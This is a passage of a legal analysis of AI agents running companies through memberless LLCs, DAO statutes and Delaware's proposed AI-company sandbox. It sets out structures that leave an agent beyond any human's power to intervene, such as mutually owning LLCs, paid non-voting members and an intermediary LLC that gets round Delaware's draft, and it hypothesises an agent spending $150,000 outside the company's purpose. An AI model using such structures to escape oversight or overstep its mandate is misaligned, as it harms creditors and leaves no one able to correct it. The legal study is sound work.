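He relies mainly on the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Limited Liability Company Act* (2014), a model for state legislatures. More than twenty states base their LLC laws on it, according to Bayern's *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*. Under the act, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Washington, D.C., has adopted this rule with an exception that lets people who hold the rights to most of the company's payouts keep it going by admitting a new member (D.C. Council, *§ 29–807.01.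 Events causing dissolution*).

The uniform act also lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list protects a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the LLC for fraud, oppression or illegality, but it omits the 90-day rule. Bayern infers that a founder can lengthen the 90 days or remove the limit. The drafters' official comment supports this inference because it classifies the rule as a default.

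The text supports Bayern's reading because the drafters put no upper limit on the extension, though they may have had a more ordinary situation in mind. Bayern gives the example of a family LLC in which the children have 30 days after the second parent's death to decide whether to become members. The company has no members while they decide, and a family with a complicated estate might reasonably want longer than 90 days.

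Delaware's rule is harder to reconcile with his argument. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 18-801. Dissolution*, an LLC dissolves if "at any time there are no members", unless someone joins within 90 days or another period that the agreement sets. The last member's personal representative, such as an executor, can agree to continue the company and become a member or nominate one. A new member can also join under a clause in the agreement written for that situation. In either case the new membership takes effect from the moment the old one ended, so the LLC is legally treated as never having been without a member.

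A Delaware agreement can therefore change the length of the period, remove the executor's option, or oblige the executor to continue the company. But nothing in the section lets the agreement waive the requirement for a new member.

New York has a similar rule with a longer period. Bayern's 2019 summary quotes the part that allows 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement", and presents it as explicit permission for an LLC to exist without members. The quotation omits the condition that immediately follows in the New York State Senate's *§ 701. Dissolution* (2014), under which the company avoids dissolution only if the last member's legal representative agrees in writing, within that period, to continue it and to the admission of a new member.

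In the New York rule, the words "unless otherwise provided in the operating agreement" introduce the exception that saves the company from dissolving. They are more naturally read as letting a founder remove that exception than as supporting Bayern. If a founder did remove it, the LLC would dissolve as soon as it had no members.

A founder could try setting the period at 500 years, since neither Delaware nor New York specifies a maximum. A judge in the third year could not say the deadline had passed. The judge might decide the company still existed, or might treat such a long period as an obvious attempt to evade the rule.

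Even if the founder loses that argument, dissolution only begins the LLC's winding up, during which someone is supposed to collect its assets, pay its debts and close it. In Delaware, the LLC can sue and defend lawsuits until someone files a certificate of cancellation. Bayern points out that winding up can take years and that software might run the process. An AI agent could keep trading in the name of a dissolved company because nobody is there to close it.

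### Versions that keep a member

Bayern proposes several alternatives in case a court requires an LLC to have a member. Each formally satisfies the requirement while making it difficult for a human to interfere.

In one version, the founder forms two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that makes it follow the software. The two companies become members of each other and the founder withdraws from both, which leaves each company as the other's only member. Corporate statutes often stop shares held in this circular way from voting, but Bayern finds no such restriction in the typical LLC statute.

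In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) calls Bayern's zero-member reading "questionable" but accepts that the pair of LLCs would work. LoPucki thinks corporations could do something similar. Delaware requires a corporation's directors to be human, but LoPucki argues that a corporation can do without a board if its charter says so. To test this, LoPucki formed a Delaware corporation with no directors, managed by an LLC. The state accepted the filing, which is some evidence for the theory but doesn't show whether a judge would uphold the arrangement.

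Another version keeps a human member who promises by contract not to intervene. Bayern considers a single friendly member unreliable, because a sole member can normally rewrite the operating agreement and take the money. A founder can make rewriting it harder by requiring an outsider's approval for any amendment, which the uniform act allows. Bayern also imagines four people who support the project and sign contracts not to interfere or seek dissolution. They can overrule the software only if all four agree.

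He then gives an extreme version of the idea. The founder pays 1,000 people, chosen largely at random, a small sum to become members. Any decision needs the approval of 990 of them. The founder pays 20 of them a little more to vote against everything. That leaves at most 980 votes in favor, so the members can never change anything.

These voting rules limit what members can do together, but they don't obviously stop one member from going to court alone. Under the uniform act, an operating agreement cannot take away a member's right to seek dissolution for fraud or illegality. Bayern suggests that separate contracts might discourage members from using such rights. But a judge might well refuse to enforce such a contract if it achieves what the operating agreement is not allowed to do.

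### Why one permissive state may be enough

Bayern's argument doesn't have to succeed in every state, because under the internal affairs doctrine courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal organization, such as who its members are, how they vote and when the company dissolves. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court described the doctrine as the principle that only one state should have authority over a corporation's internal affairs.

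If Virginia's courts accepted a memberless LLC and it did business in California, a California court would ordinarily use Virginia law to decide whether it needed a member. An LLC usually has to register before doing business in another state, but registration does not ordinarily change its internal rules, as Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) notes. He adds that a company that fails to register often faces little more than a temporary bar on suing in that state's courts.

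The doctrine does not cover a company's dealings with outsiders. If the translation business mistranslates a medicine label and injures someone in California, Virginia's rules on membership don't decide whether the company was negligent. But the right to sue on the company's behalf is generally an internal matter. If one state allowed LLCs without members, there could be nobody entitled to bring such a suit in any court in the country.

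### Would a court accept it?

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that courts would refuse to recognize an LLC without members. His main point is that LLC statutes assume there will be members. New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so in his view a company with no members is no longer an LLC. He also notes that the New York statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which he takes as a sign that lawmakers expected humans to be in control. He accepts a short gap while the company finds a new member, but argues that a permanent one would defeat the purpose of the statute, and that judges avoid readings that produce absurd results. Bayern's 2019 essay quotes and answers him in detail.

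Bayern answers the objections about wording well. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and its rule on dissolution already provides for a company that temporarily has no members. Companies have managed other companies for decades, despite the statute's personal pronouns. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for finding one. The uniform act also allows this, so that lawyers can keep a "shelf" company ready for a future client.

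These examples show that an LLC without members is conceptually possible, but they are less useful against Scherer's argument about purpose. Bayern's company is designed never to have another member, unlike a shelf company, which is meant to acquire one.

Bayern also argues that a court would have little reason to intervene. He imagines a robot that causes its memberless LLC to buy a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbors discover that a robot controls the company. He asks whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money, or whether the state should auction it. The LLC's lack of a member has not caused anyone a loss, and Bayern doubts that the neighbors would have standing to complain.

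Bayern is probably right that such a case would rarely reach a judge. But his example contains no wrongdoing. If the robot had squandered the $350,000, no one would have had standing to challenge the misuse. Bayern would treat that as a separate question, because he thinks lawmakers should respond to particular abuses instead of banning the structure.

Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, agrees in a footnote that the uniform act's list of mandatory rules omits the 90-day limit. He reasons that lawmakers would have included it if they had wanted to forbid memberless LLCs. In the main text, however, he describes entities without human managers as "likely prohibited" and says that the lawfulness of a memberless LLC after 90 days "remains uncertain". "Uncertain" is more consistent with the argument in his footnote. His position is unclear partly because he discusses companies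 without managers and companies without members together, although an LLC could have a human manager and no member.

Fagan would solve the problem by finding an owner for the AI system. If the system can be traced to its creator, he would usually give the creator ownership of what it produces, much as the owner of a cow owns her calf. If it can't be traced, he would give ownership to the first person who gains access to it and takes custody, and offer a bounty where taking custody would not otherwise be worthwhile. A new owner would have a reason to look after the system's money. But in Bayern's arrangement the LLC already owns the software, so a court would need another rule to decide who owns the LLC.

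### A federal judge's remark

In *Hellerstein v. Desert Lifestyles* (2018), federal judge Richard Boulware had to work out the citizenship of a California LLC. Federal courts can hear some disputes only because the parties are citizens of different states, and they generally treat an LLC as a citizen of every state where its members are citizens. This test can't be applied to an LLC with no members.

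*The Memberless LLC And Diversity*, a post on a corporate law blog, quotes Judge Boulware's observation that California's version of the uniform act "has no procedure for creating a manager-managed LLC without members". The blogger was at first inclined to disagree, since a California corporation can exist before it has shareholders, but then found support for the judge in provisions that refer to an LLC having one or more members "upon formation".

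The remark is about how an LLC begins, and Bayern's LLC begins with a member. Boulware did mention that an LLC might later lose its members through death, inactivity or abandonment, and that dissolution could follow, but not whether an operating agreement can prevent it. The case also did not concern software or misspent money. At most, it suggests that California would not accept a company formed without members, though Virginia does.

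No court appears to have ruled on Bayern's fourth step. Even the law on ordinary LLC dissolutions is not fully settled. New York's highest court has never considered the test that lower courts apply when a member asks them to dissolve an LLC, according to New York Business Divorce's *What's the Purpose of Your LLC* (2026).

### LoPucki's warning about crime and competition

Bayern sees few general disadvantages in memberless entities, because software can already do much the same things through a company whose human owner cooperates. LoPucki replies that the human owner matters, because the police can arrest that person and friends and relatives can apply pressure. Software that controls a company without human participation has no freedom or reputation among friends to lose, so LoPucki expects such companies to have their greatest advantage in crime.

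AI-run companies would also be easy to copy. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90% chance of banning them. If a program set up a company in each, one would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one surviving would be about 65%.

LoPucki offers no example of a memberless LLC that committed a crime, so the prediction that one would rests on incentives. Civil claims may also be weaker deterrents against a memberless company, since there may be nobody behind it whose savings are at risk.

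It may also be hard to tell that a company has no human behind it. LoPucki describes a study in which researchers sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 firms in 181 countries. Almost half the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22% required no identity documents. Operating agreements are usually private, and Bayern himself notes that a founder could falsely name a member, or rewrite the agreement if someone discovered the arrangement.

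Bayern thinks a legislature that disliked memberless LLCs could easily ban them. LoPucki disagrees, because states compete for the fees that companies pay. These fees supplied more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state that imposed stricter rules would lose business because founders could form their companies in a more permissive state, and under the internal affairs doctrine that state's rules would still govern the companies when they operated elsewhere.

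LoPucki's main evidence was Congress's failure, over nearly a decade, to make companies disclose who ultimately owns or controls them. A 2016 estimate put the bill's chance of passing at 1%. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted companies formed in the United States. LoPucki was therefore too pessimistic about the law's passage, but only slightly too pessimistic about its effect. Delaware's draft bill, which would forbid an AIC without a member, is modest evidence against the prediction that a state dependent on these fees will not act.

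### Who could act over the $150,000

Suppose the founder of the translation business puts its $400,000 into an LLC in a state that follows the uniform act. The operating agreement removes the 90-day limit and leaves all decisions to the AI agent. The founder then withdraws, and the agent spends $150,000 on something outside the company's purpose.

Any claim to recover the money from the recipient belongs to the LLC, and the agent decides whether to pursue it. In an ordinary company, a member could bring a derivative suit, usually after asking those in charge to sue or showing that asking would be pointless. This LLC has no member to bring that suit or to use a member's right to inspect the books, so the loss may go undetected.

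Court-ordered dissolution has the same problem, because the right to apply for it belongs mainly to members. D.C.'s version of the uniform act lets a court dissolve an LLC "on application by a member", and Delaware allows an application by or for a member or manager. New York requires an application "by or for a member" (Justia, *702*, 2015).

The founder might still have a financial interest. As Bayern notes, the uniform act gives former members a share of payouts unless the operating agreement provides otherwise. That could give the founder the kind of motive William Morice had, but not a member's right to sue or see the books. A founder who wanted the company to have no owner would probably have given up the payouts too.

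Bayern's other versions do leave someone with a member's rights:

| Arrangement | Who has a member's rights | What may prevent their use |
|---|---|---|
| Two LLCs that own each other | Each LLC, over the other | The same agent controls both |
| One member who promised not to intervene | That member | A lawsuit might break the promise |
| 1,000 members who cannot outvote the software | Probably each member individually | Each has little or nothing at stake |

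If the founder's cousin is the member who promised not to intervene, the cousin could still bring a derivative suit and risk being sued for breaking the promise. The agent might have the LLC sue the cousin, but the LLC would struggle to show a loss if the derivative suit had recovered $150,000 for it.

Even if 1,000 members shared the company's profits equally, recovering the full $150,000 would be worth only $150 to each of them. A member who had accepted a small payment to join would be unlikely to start an expensive lawsuit for that.

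The law works better when the founder did not plan for the LLC to have no members. According to New York Business Divorce, LLCs without operating agreements are very common in New York, so the statutory rules apply to them. Suppose the founder and only member of such an LLC dies on June 1, while the agent keeps running the business. The founder's legal representative has until November 28 to continue the company and either become a member or have an assignee become one. For a Delaware LLC, the deadline would be August 30. The new member could then inspect the accounts, replace the agent and have the LLC pursue the recipient of the money.

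If the LLC has already dissolved by the time the executor hears about it, the executor can still intervene. In Delaware, the executor can ask the court to wind it up, or can usually revive it if nobody has filed a certificate of cancellation. New York also lets a member's legal representative or assignee ask a court to wind up a dissolved LLC and appoint a receiver, under *N.Y. Limited Liability Company Law Section 703* (Public.Law). If the founder withdraws while alive, as Bayern proposes, there is no executor to do any of this.

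Delaware gives outsiders a broader right, but only after someone has cancelled the LLC by filing a certificate of cancellation. An agent trying to keep the company trading has no reason to file one. If the LLC is cancelled this way, a creditor, or anyone else who shows good cause, can ask the Court of Chancery to appoint a receiver with power to collect the company's property and sue on its behalf.

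Delaware judges can sometimes go beyond the statute. In *In re Carlisle Etcetera* (2015), the company's board had split two to two, and its chief executive was running the business without oversight. The court allowed an investor that held an economic interest, but was not a member, to seek dissolution on grounds of fairness. A memberless LLC whose founder had given up all rights to payouts might have no such investor.

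A founder who wants the business to outlast its owners but remain supervised could name an outside enforcer. Delaware lets an LLC agreement give rights to someone who is not a party to it. The agreement could let the enforcer see the bank records, dismiss the agent and require the LLC to sue. It should state these rights expressly, because the enforcer could not count on a court to allow a derivative suit by someone who is neither a member nor an assignee. It should also specify who replaces the enforcer, since Delaware's LLC statute does not require one and has no procedure for filling a vacancy.

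## What DAO statutes put in place of a manager

Unlike Bayern's memberless LLC, where nobody has a member's right to complain, a DAO usually has many people who might complain. But it is often unclear who owns the DAO, who runs it, or whether it is a legal entity.

A DAO keeps its money and many of its rules in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out set instructions, such as paying a supplier once a vote passes. Holders of the DAO's governance tokens can propose and vote on payments or rule changes. They can trade these tokens much as they would shares, often revealing only a digital wallet address.

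An AI agent fits easily into this arrangement. It normally runs on ordinary servers, so it isn't itself a smart contract, but an owner can give it the key to a wallet. The smart contracts then accept its votes and payment instructions, as they would from anyone with the right key.

### DAOs with no legal form

If a DAO has not registered as a legal entity, an American court may treat it as a general partnership. Two or more persons who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to be. Partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts, so a creditor can generally collect whatever the partnership fails to pay from any one of them.

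In November 2021, a thief took about $55 million after a developer of bZx, a system for lending and trading cryptocurrency, fell for a phishing message. Some of the users who lost money sued for negligence in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*. In March 2023, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss their claim, because the complaint plausibly described the holders of governance tokens, who could vote on how to run the business and use its money, as partners. *With New DAO Law on the Books, Utah Joins Race with Wyoming* (2023), by the law firm Proskauer, notes that this exposed the holders to joint and several liability, under which any one of them might have to pay for the whole loss.

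*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) concerned Lido, a service that pools customers' cryptocurrency and earns rewards for helping to run the Ethereum blockchain. An investor who had lost money on Lido's tokens claimed that Lido should have registered them as securities. Another federal judge in California let the claim proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because the complaint alleged that they had meaningfully participated in running Lido. The judge dismissed the claim against a fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint did not allege enough participation. Both rulings came at an early stage, when a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true.

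If participation makes someone a partner, a token holder who reads proposals and votes is at greater risk of liability than one who ignores them. The rule therefore discourages members from giving a DAO the attention it needs. It is also hard to apply when an AI agent casts the votes, because the agent is not a person and cannot be a partner, and the people who left everything to it can say that they were only investors. A claimant's best reply is probably that the person whose tokens the agent votes took part through the agent. If one person owns the whole business, the claimant doesn't need to show a partnership, because that owner is personally liable for its debts.

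*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* shows how a regulator can sue a DAO that has no address. In 2021 the founders of bZx transferred control of it from their company to its token holders, and the DAO later took the name Ooki. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, sued the DAO for offering leveraged trading illegally and without registering. The CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Judge William Orrick held that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, but he also wanted the CFTC to serve at least one identifiable token holder, so it served the two founders.

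Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment that imposed a $643,542 penalty, permanently banned the DAO from trading and registering, and ordered its website shut down. The CFTC won the judgment without identifying most of the token holders. However, it was enforcing trading rules, and nobody in the case was trying to recover misspent money for the DAO.

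### What the statutes require

DAO statutes give token holders limited liability if the organization meets certain conditions. Vermont passed the first American one in 2018. Wyoming followed in 2021, Tennessee in 2022 and Utah in 2023, and New Hampshire's took effect in July 2025. The Marshall Islands passed a DAO act in 2022.

Wyoming has two legal forms for DAOs. The *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement*, amended by *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022), created a type of LLC. *Enrolled Act No. 23, Senate* (2024) introduced the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association for groups of at least 100 members, and *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) revised that form, effective July 1, 2026. Under Vermont's *Limited Liability Companies* statute, a blockchain company is an ordinary LLC whose operating agreement must cover some additional subjects. Utah's *Decentralized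 Autonomous Organization Act*, as enacted in 2023, makes the DAO a separate kind of entity.

| | Wyoming DAO LLC | Wyoming nonprofit association | Vermont blockchain LLC | Utah DAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum members | One | 100 | One | One |
| Named person or agent | Registered agent | An agent or administrator can receive court papers; failing both, a member can | Agent for court papers | Registered agent, one individual organizer and an individual legal representative |
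| Fiduciary duties | None for members by default, though they must act in good faith | None for members by default | Loyalty and care, which the operating agreement can narrow | None from a person's role alone |
| Information | No separate right to records that are on an open blockchain | Records material to a member's rights and duties | Records, with reasonable restrictions | Public code, by-laws and transactions |
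| Changing the code | Must be possible | Founders can rule it out | Agreement must set voting procedures for changes | Possible, but the new code must meet the formation rules |
| Main grounds for dissolution | A year of inaction; no human in control; all members gone | Fewer than 100 members, unless it converts | 90 days without a member; a court order that a member requests | None in the DAO act; ordinary LLC law fills gaps |

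Vermont relies most on living members. Its operating agreements cannot unreasonably restrict a member's right to sue or see records. They also cannot change the requirement to wind up a company after an event such as 90 days without a member, so Bayern's argument would be harder to make there than under the uniform act. If the last member of a Vermont company dies, that member's legal representative can wind it up. Failing that, people who hold rights to the company's payouts can appoint someone to do it, or one of them can ask a court to appoint someone. The statute does not give these powers to unpaid suppliers or disappointed customers.

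Utah's act gives more people a role but imposes few duties on them. The legal representative signs contracts and does other things that software cannot do on a blockchain, but is not personally liable for acts on the DAO's behalf. The organizer can ask the state to hide their name and address from the public. The act also requires decision-making to be spread among multiple persons, which is hard to reconcile with its minimum of one member. This requirement may be intended to stop one person from controlling the organization, but it doesn't oblige any of those people to check what an agent does.

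Under the act, if a Utah DAO refuses to pay an enforceable judgment, the members who voted against paying may owe the money in proportion to their share of the voting rights. A person who deploys or upgrades faulty code may also be liable after a serious failure, but only if they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence.

Tennessee has stayed closer to Wyoming's original law and goes furthest in letting software take over. It still allows an organization's articles to make it "smart contract-managed", which gives the smart contract the management powers unless the articles or operating agreement provide otherwise. Under the Tennessee Code's *Dissolution* section, a majority vote ends an organization only if its members manage it. The other grounds, none of which requires a human to be in control, are the end of a fixed term, an event specified in the organization's documents, a year of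 inaction, and an order from the secretary of state because the organization no longer has a lawful purpose.

Tennessee defines a smart contract as a program that runs on a shared ledger, as quoted by Proskauer, and an AI agent does not meet that definition. A founder could get around this by using a simple smart contract that executes commands from whoever holds a certain key, and giving the key to the agent. As long as the agent did something lawful at least once a year, the listed grounds might never apply.

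### A hundred members who need not do anything

Wyoming's nonprofit association must have at least 100 members, which seems like a strong safeguard. If an agent misspends the association's money, all of them should have an interest in finding out. Each member can ask for an electronic copy of material records, and the association must justify any restrictions on access. A member can also bring a claim against the association.

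A member is anyone who may take part in choosing the administrators or developing policy, whether or not they ever do. If the association's rules don't cover admission, buying a token that carries a vote is enough to join. Membership alone creates no fiduciary duty. Members can't receive profits, but the association can pay them reasonable compensation for services. A hundred people with no money at stake may be no more attentive than the paid strangers in Bayern's example.

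The 2026 amendments also made the 100-member minimum less important. An association that falls below it now automatically becomes an ordinary nonprofit association if it qualifies as one, unless its own rules provide otherwise. The *Wyoming Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* requires only two members for that form, so an association could lose 98 of its 100 members and still exist.

### Wyoming's requirement of human control

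Wyoming's original DAO LLC law let founders choose an "algorithmically managed" company, in which the smart contract had the management powers. Proskauer points out that this could make it harder to hold anyone liable. Courts can sometimes make owners who abuse limited liability pay the company's debts, which lawyers call veil piercing. If only a program has managed the company, a judge looking for someone responsible may find that no person made the decisions.

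The 2022 amendments removed that option. Wyoming Statutes' *Management* now gives management to the members, or to the members and any applicable smart contracts. The articles of organization must establish how the members will manage the company and to what extent algorithms will manage it. Members can still let an AI agent do nearly everything in their name.

Wyoming Statutes' *Dissolution* contains the stronger safeguard. A DAO LLC must dissolve if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". Any interested party can ask a court to order this, and the court must do so if it finds that no human is in control.

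According to staff comments in the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022), a working draft of the bill, this procedure was meant partly for a DAO with no human left in control. The draft would have sent petitions to the secretary of state, with 90 days to investigate and respond. The staff had heard suggestions that this was the wrong office, so they offered wording that sent petitions to a court instead, and the legislature adopted it. A judge can order a company to dissolve, but the petitioner now has to find the evidence. Someone outside the company may have no way to tell whether a vote came from a person or from an AI agent with that person's key.

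The law also doesn't define "control" or "interested party". A founder who never checks on the agent but could take back its key at any time probably has control in the sense of being able to stop it. A court could instead ask whether the founder makes any decisions. The staff comment refers to a DAO in which no human "remained" in control, which supports treating even an inattentive founder as having control.

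Neither Wyoming's DAO LLC chapter nor Utah's act creates a special entity for AI agents. An agent almost certainly cannot become a member in its own name, because both laws reserve membership for persons. But a second company that the agent runs could hold the tokens, much like the pair of LLCs that own each other. Someone could challenge that arrangement under Wyoming's rule on human control, but not under Tennessee's list of dissolution grounds.

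### Weaker duties and fewer records

By default, a member of a Wyoming DAO LLC owes the company and other members no fiduciary duty, only the duty of good faith and fair dealing that the law implies in every contract. Unless the founders impose stricter duties in the articles or operating agreement, a member who holds most of the votes can ignore the business without breaching a duty of care. The company's documents must include a prominent notice that members' rights may differ from those in other LLCs.

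Members cannot demand separate copies of information that is already on an open blockchain. This is reasonable for a list of payments, which anyone can read without the company's help. But a blockchain usually shows only that a sum moved from one address to another at a certain time, not whether the recipient did any work. A member can probably still ask for invoices and emails that are not on the blockchain, because ordinary LLC law applies wherever it is consistent with the DAO chapter.

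Wyoming does require some human contact details. A registered agent receives court papers for the company, so a claimant avoids the difficulty the CFTC had in serving Ooki. According to the Wyoming Secretary of State, registered agents must also keep the names and addresses of a company's managers, members or similar people, and the details of a natural person authorized to receive messages from the agent, for use by law enforcement and state agencies. The list may soon be out of date if tokens change hands every day, and the contact person has no duty to supervise anything.

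### Code that somebody can change

Wyoming requires every smart contract a DAO LLC uses to be updatable. The company must amend its articles when it changes the code, and the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023) extended that duty to changes in the public address that identifies the code.

The requirement matters partly because the smart contract overrides the articles where they conflict, apart from a few compulsory statements, and the articles override the operating agreement. A programming mistake can therefore change members' legal rights, and nobody could restore the rights the founders intended if the code could not be corrected.

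*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned Tornado Cash, software that mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide where they came from. Its developers had permanently given up the ability to change some of its smart contracts, which put that code beyond anyone's control. The Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 under a law that lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the unchangeable contracts were not property under that law because nobody could own them or stop others from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

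The ruling interpreted a sanctions law. It did not decide whether courts can reach money that passes through such code, and it did not address contracts that someone can still change. But it points to a practical limit on any remedy, because a judge's order to replace a program or return money held in it has no effect if no person can carry it out.

Wyoming's DAO LLC rule is meant to prevent that situation, but it doesn't specify who must be able to update the code. If updates need a majority vote and the AI agent controls most of the tokens, the code is legally changeable, but no human can change it without the agent's votes. Wyoming's nonprofit associations lack even this protection, because their rules are allowed to make the technology "fully immutable".

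### Which grounds for dissolution need living members

A Wyoming DAO LLC can end in seven ways. Some require members to vote or sell their tokens, while others could work even if no human was paying attention.

| Event that dissolves the company | Could it happen if only an AI agent is active? |
|---|---|
| A fixed term expires | Yes, if the founder set one |
| An event specified in the code, articles or operating agreement occurs | Yes, if the founder specified one |
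| A majority of members votes for it | Not without the agent's votes, if it controls most of them |
| The company approves no proposals and takes no actions for a year | No, because the agent keeps acting |
| The company no longer performs a lawful purpose | Yes |
| No natural person is in control | Yes |
| All members have withdrawn | Only if inactive members also give up their tokens |

Wyoming's one-year rule would apply to a DAO whose members had all lost interest, as long as its software also stopped. It doesn't work against a DAO run by an agent that pays for its own servers every month, because the company only has to approve proposals or take actions, and most judges would probably count a payment as an action whoever decided on it. Wyoming could fix this by requiring a human decision at least once a year.

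The rule on withdrawal has a similar gap. Unless the company's documents provide otherwise, people stop being members when they dispose of everything that gives them a vote or a financial right. Someone who has forgotten about a token or lost the key to its wallet still owns the token. The effect of a member's death is less clear, because the DAO rule refers to transferring or selling tokens and doesn't mention death.

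When one of these events occurs, the company itself is supposed to file a statement that it intends to dissolve. If an AI agent runs the company, the agent would have to file the statement, even though its goal may require the company to continue. An interested party's right to go to court therefore matters more than the list of events.

A founder can make better use of the second ground in the table by writing articles that dissolve the company unless a named human confirms every 90 days that they are still supervising it. The smart contract could then release the money to a named liquidator, who would pay the debts and close the company. This would work even if every member had died, as long as the agent never got the key needed to confirm.

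### The translation business as a Wyoming DAO LLC

Suppose the founder puts the translation business and its $400,000 into a Wyoming DAO LLC with 100 tokens, each carrying one vote and an equal share of the company's value. The founder keeps 60 tokens in a wallet that the AI agent operates. Forty early customers receive one token each and never vote. The articles limit the company to translation, but the agent proposes spending $150,000 on something else and votes the founder's tokens to approve the payment.

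Any customer can see on the blockchain that the money has gone. The customer would need the invoice to find out what the money bought, and can probably demand it as a member. The customer can probably also bring a derivative suit under ordinary LLC law. But even if the company recovered the full $150,000, one token's share would be only $1,500.

The founder is the obvious defendant, because the agent used the founder's votes. But by default the founder owed no duty of care, and leaving the wallet to an agent may not be bad faith. The founder could also argue that the smart contract permitted the payment and overrides the articles. That argument seems weak, because a program that can send money anywhere doesn't require the company to spend it outside its purpose, so the articles and the code don't conflict. The customer might still do better to have the company sue the recipient, especially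 if the recipient knew the payment was improper.

While the founder is alive and able to take back the wallet, a court would probably find that a natural person controls the company. If the founder dies and only the agent has the key, the customers' 40 votes cannot defeat the agent's 60. The founder's executor may be entitled to the tokens but cannot use them. Anyone who can prove these facts has a strong case for dissolution.

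The supplier with the unpaid $60,000 invoice and the customers all have a good claim to be interested parties. If the $190,000 left after paying the supplier were divided by token, each customer would receive $1,900 before legal costs, which is more than the $1,500 at stake in the derivative suit. Whoever winds up the company could also have it pursue the missing $150,000. This is an advantage over the memberless LLC, where an outsider might have no way to start the winding up.

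Collecting the money could still be difficult. A court order doesn't give the liquidator the key to the wallet, and changing the smart contract requires votes that the agent controls. If the developer or the agent's hosting provider can retrieve the key, the court could order them to hand it over. Otherwise, the company may be legally dissolved while the agent continues to spend the company's money.

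Utah law would give the supplier another possible defendant while the founder is alive. Suppose the supplier wins a $60,000 judgment against a Utah DAO with the same tokens, and the agent votes the founder's 60% against paying it. The founder could then owe 60% of the judgment, or $36,000. The founder would argue that the agent cast the vote, but Utah lets a proxy exercise a member's rights, and a court could treat the agent as the founder's means of voting. If the agent ignored the judgment without holding a vote, Utah's provision on such votes would not apply to anyone.

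## Proposed companies for AI managers that must have an owner

Wyoming's DAO law requires a human to control the company but doesn't define control. Under Delaware's draft bill, an AI agent would instead openly manage the company, and one named owner would have to keep it funded and answer for some of what it did.

AI agents already run businesses on a small scale. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. An agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the employees.

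### How an artificial intelligence company would work

The plan came out of Delaware's AI Commission. In 2025, one of the commission's subcommittees worked on a framework for testing AI agents in corporate governance, while Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez formed her own group to look at possible structures (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, was the main drafter of the bill that followed in June 2026.

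One part of the bill sets out the rules for artificial intelligence companies (AICs), and the other creates a regulatory sandbox. A sandbox is a program in which officials let selected businesses try something new under supervision, with some of the usual rules suspended. Nobody could form an AIC outside the sandbox.

A committee with ten voting members would decide who gets into the program. The members would include the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of Delaware and the chair of the AI Commission. The Secretary of State would chair the committee and appoint two of its members. She would also run the program day to day, though she could delegate that job.

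An applicant must describe the risks to customers and outsiders, explain how it would close the business, and swear that it can shut the agent down. It can ask for exemptions from particular state rules, but the agency responsible for a rule can refuse. Criminal and consumer protection law always apply. Each test can last up to 24 months. The sandbox lasts 30 months, and the act expires 36 months after it becomes law.

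An AIC can pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but its founding certificate must describe that purpose in reasonable detail. The description matters more than it would in an ordinary company because, under the Delaware General Assembly draft, an AIC can act only within its stated purpose. If it goes outside that purpose, officials may suspend the test and a court may dissolve the company. The certificate is public, so a supplier or a journalist could read it. The member can amend the purpose at any time, but a business that strayed from its approved application could still lose its place in the sandbox.

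Read literally, the draft would stop an AIC from serving individuals. An AIC can test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and the definition of "entity" excludes individuals. The translation business could therefore sell to a drug maker but not to a tourist. This may be a drafting mistake, because the draft also requires an AIC to tell counterparties how to complain about consumer protection violations.

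### Keeping an owner in place

An AIC has exactly one member. The draft's provisions on AICs allow the member to be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, LLC or statutory trust (a business entity that founders register with the state, unlike an ordinary trust). Under the sandbox rules, however, only an entity can apply, and the applicant must become the member. The founder of the translation business would therefore have to set up something like an LLC to own the AIC.

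Under the draft, the member should also name a representative, who must be a living human being. The company's registered agent, which accepts court papers for it, must keep the representative's contact details and forward those papers. A representative who accepts the job agrees that Delaware's courts can hear claims against them over the company's business. But the draft gives the representative no duty to supervise the AI agent.

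If an AIC has no member, it dissolves. The operating agreement can't change this, so Bayern's method of creating a memberless LLC doesn't work here. An AIC also has no equivalent of the 90 days that a Delaware LLC has to find a new member. Membership ends automatically on the member's death, bankruptcy or dissolution, among other events. The member can sell only the whole interest, and only to someone eligible. The sale doesn't take effect until the public certificate names the new member.

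The draft also says that an AIC may not be the member of an AIC. This stops two AICs from owning each other directly, but an ordinary LLC placed between them would get around it:

1. The first AIC owns an LLC, which is the member of the second AIC.
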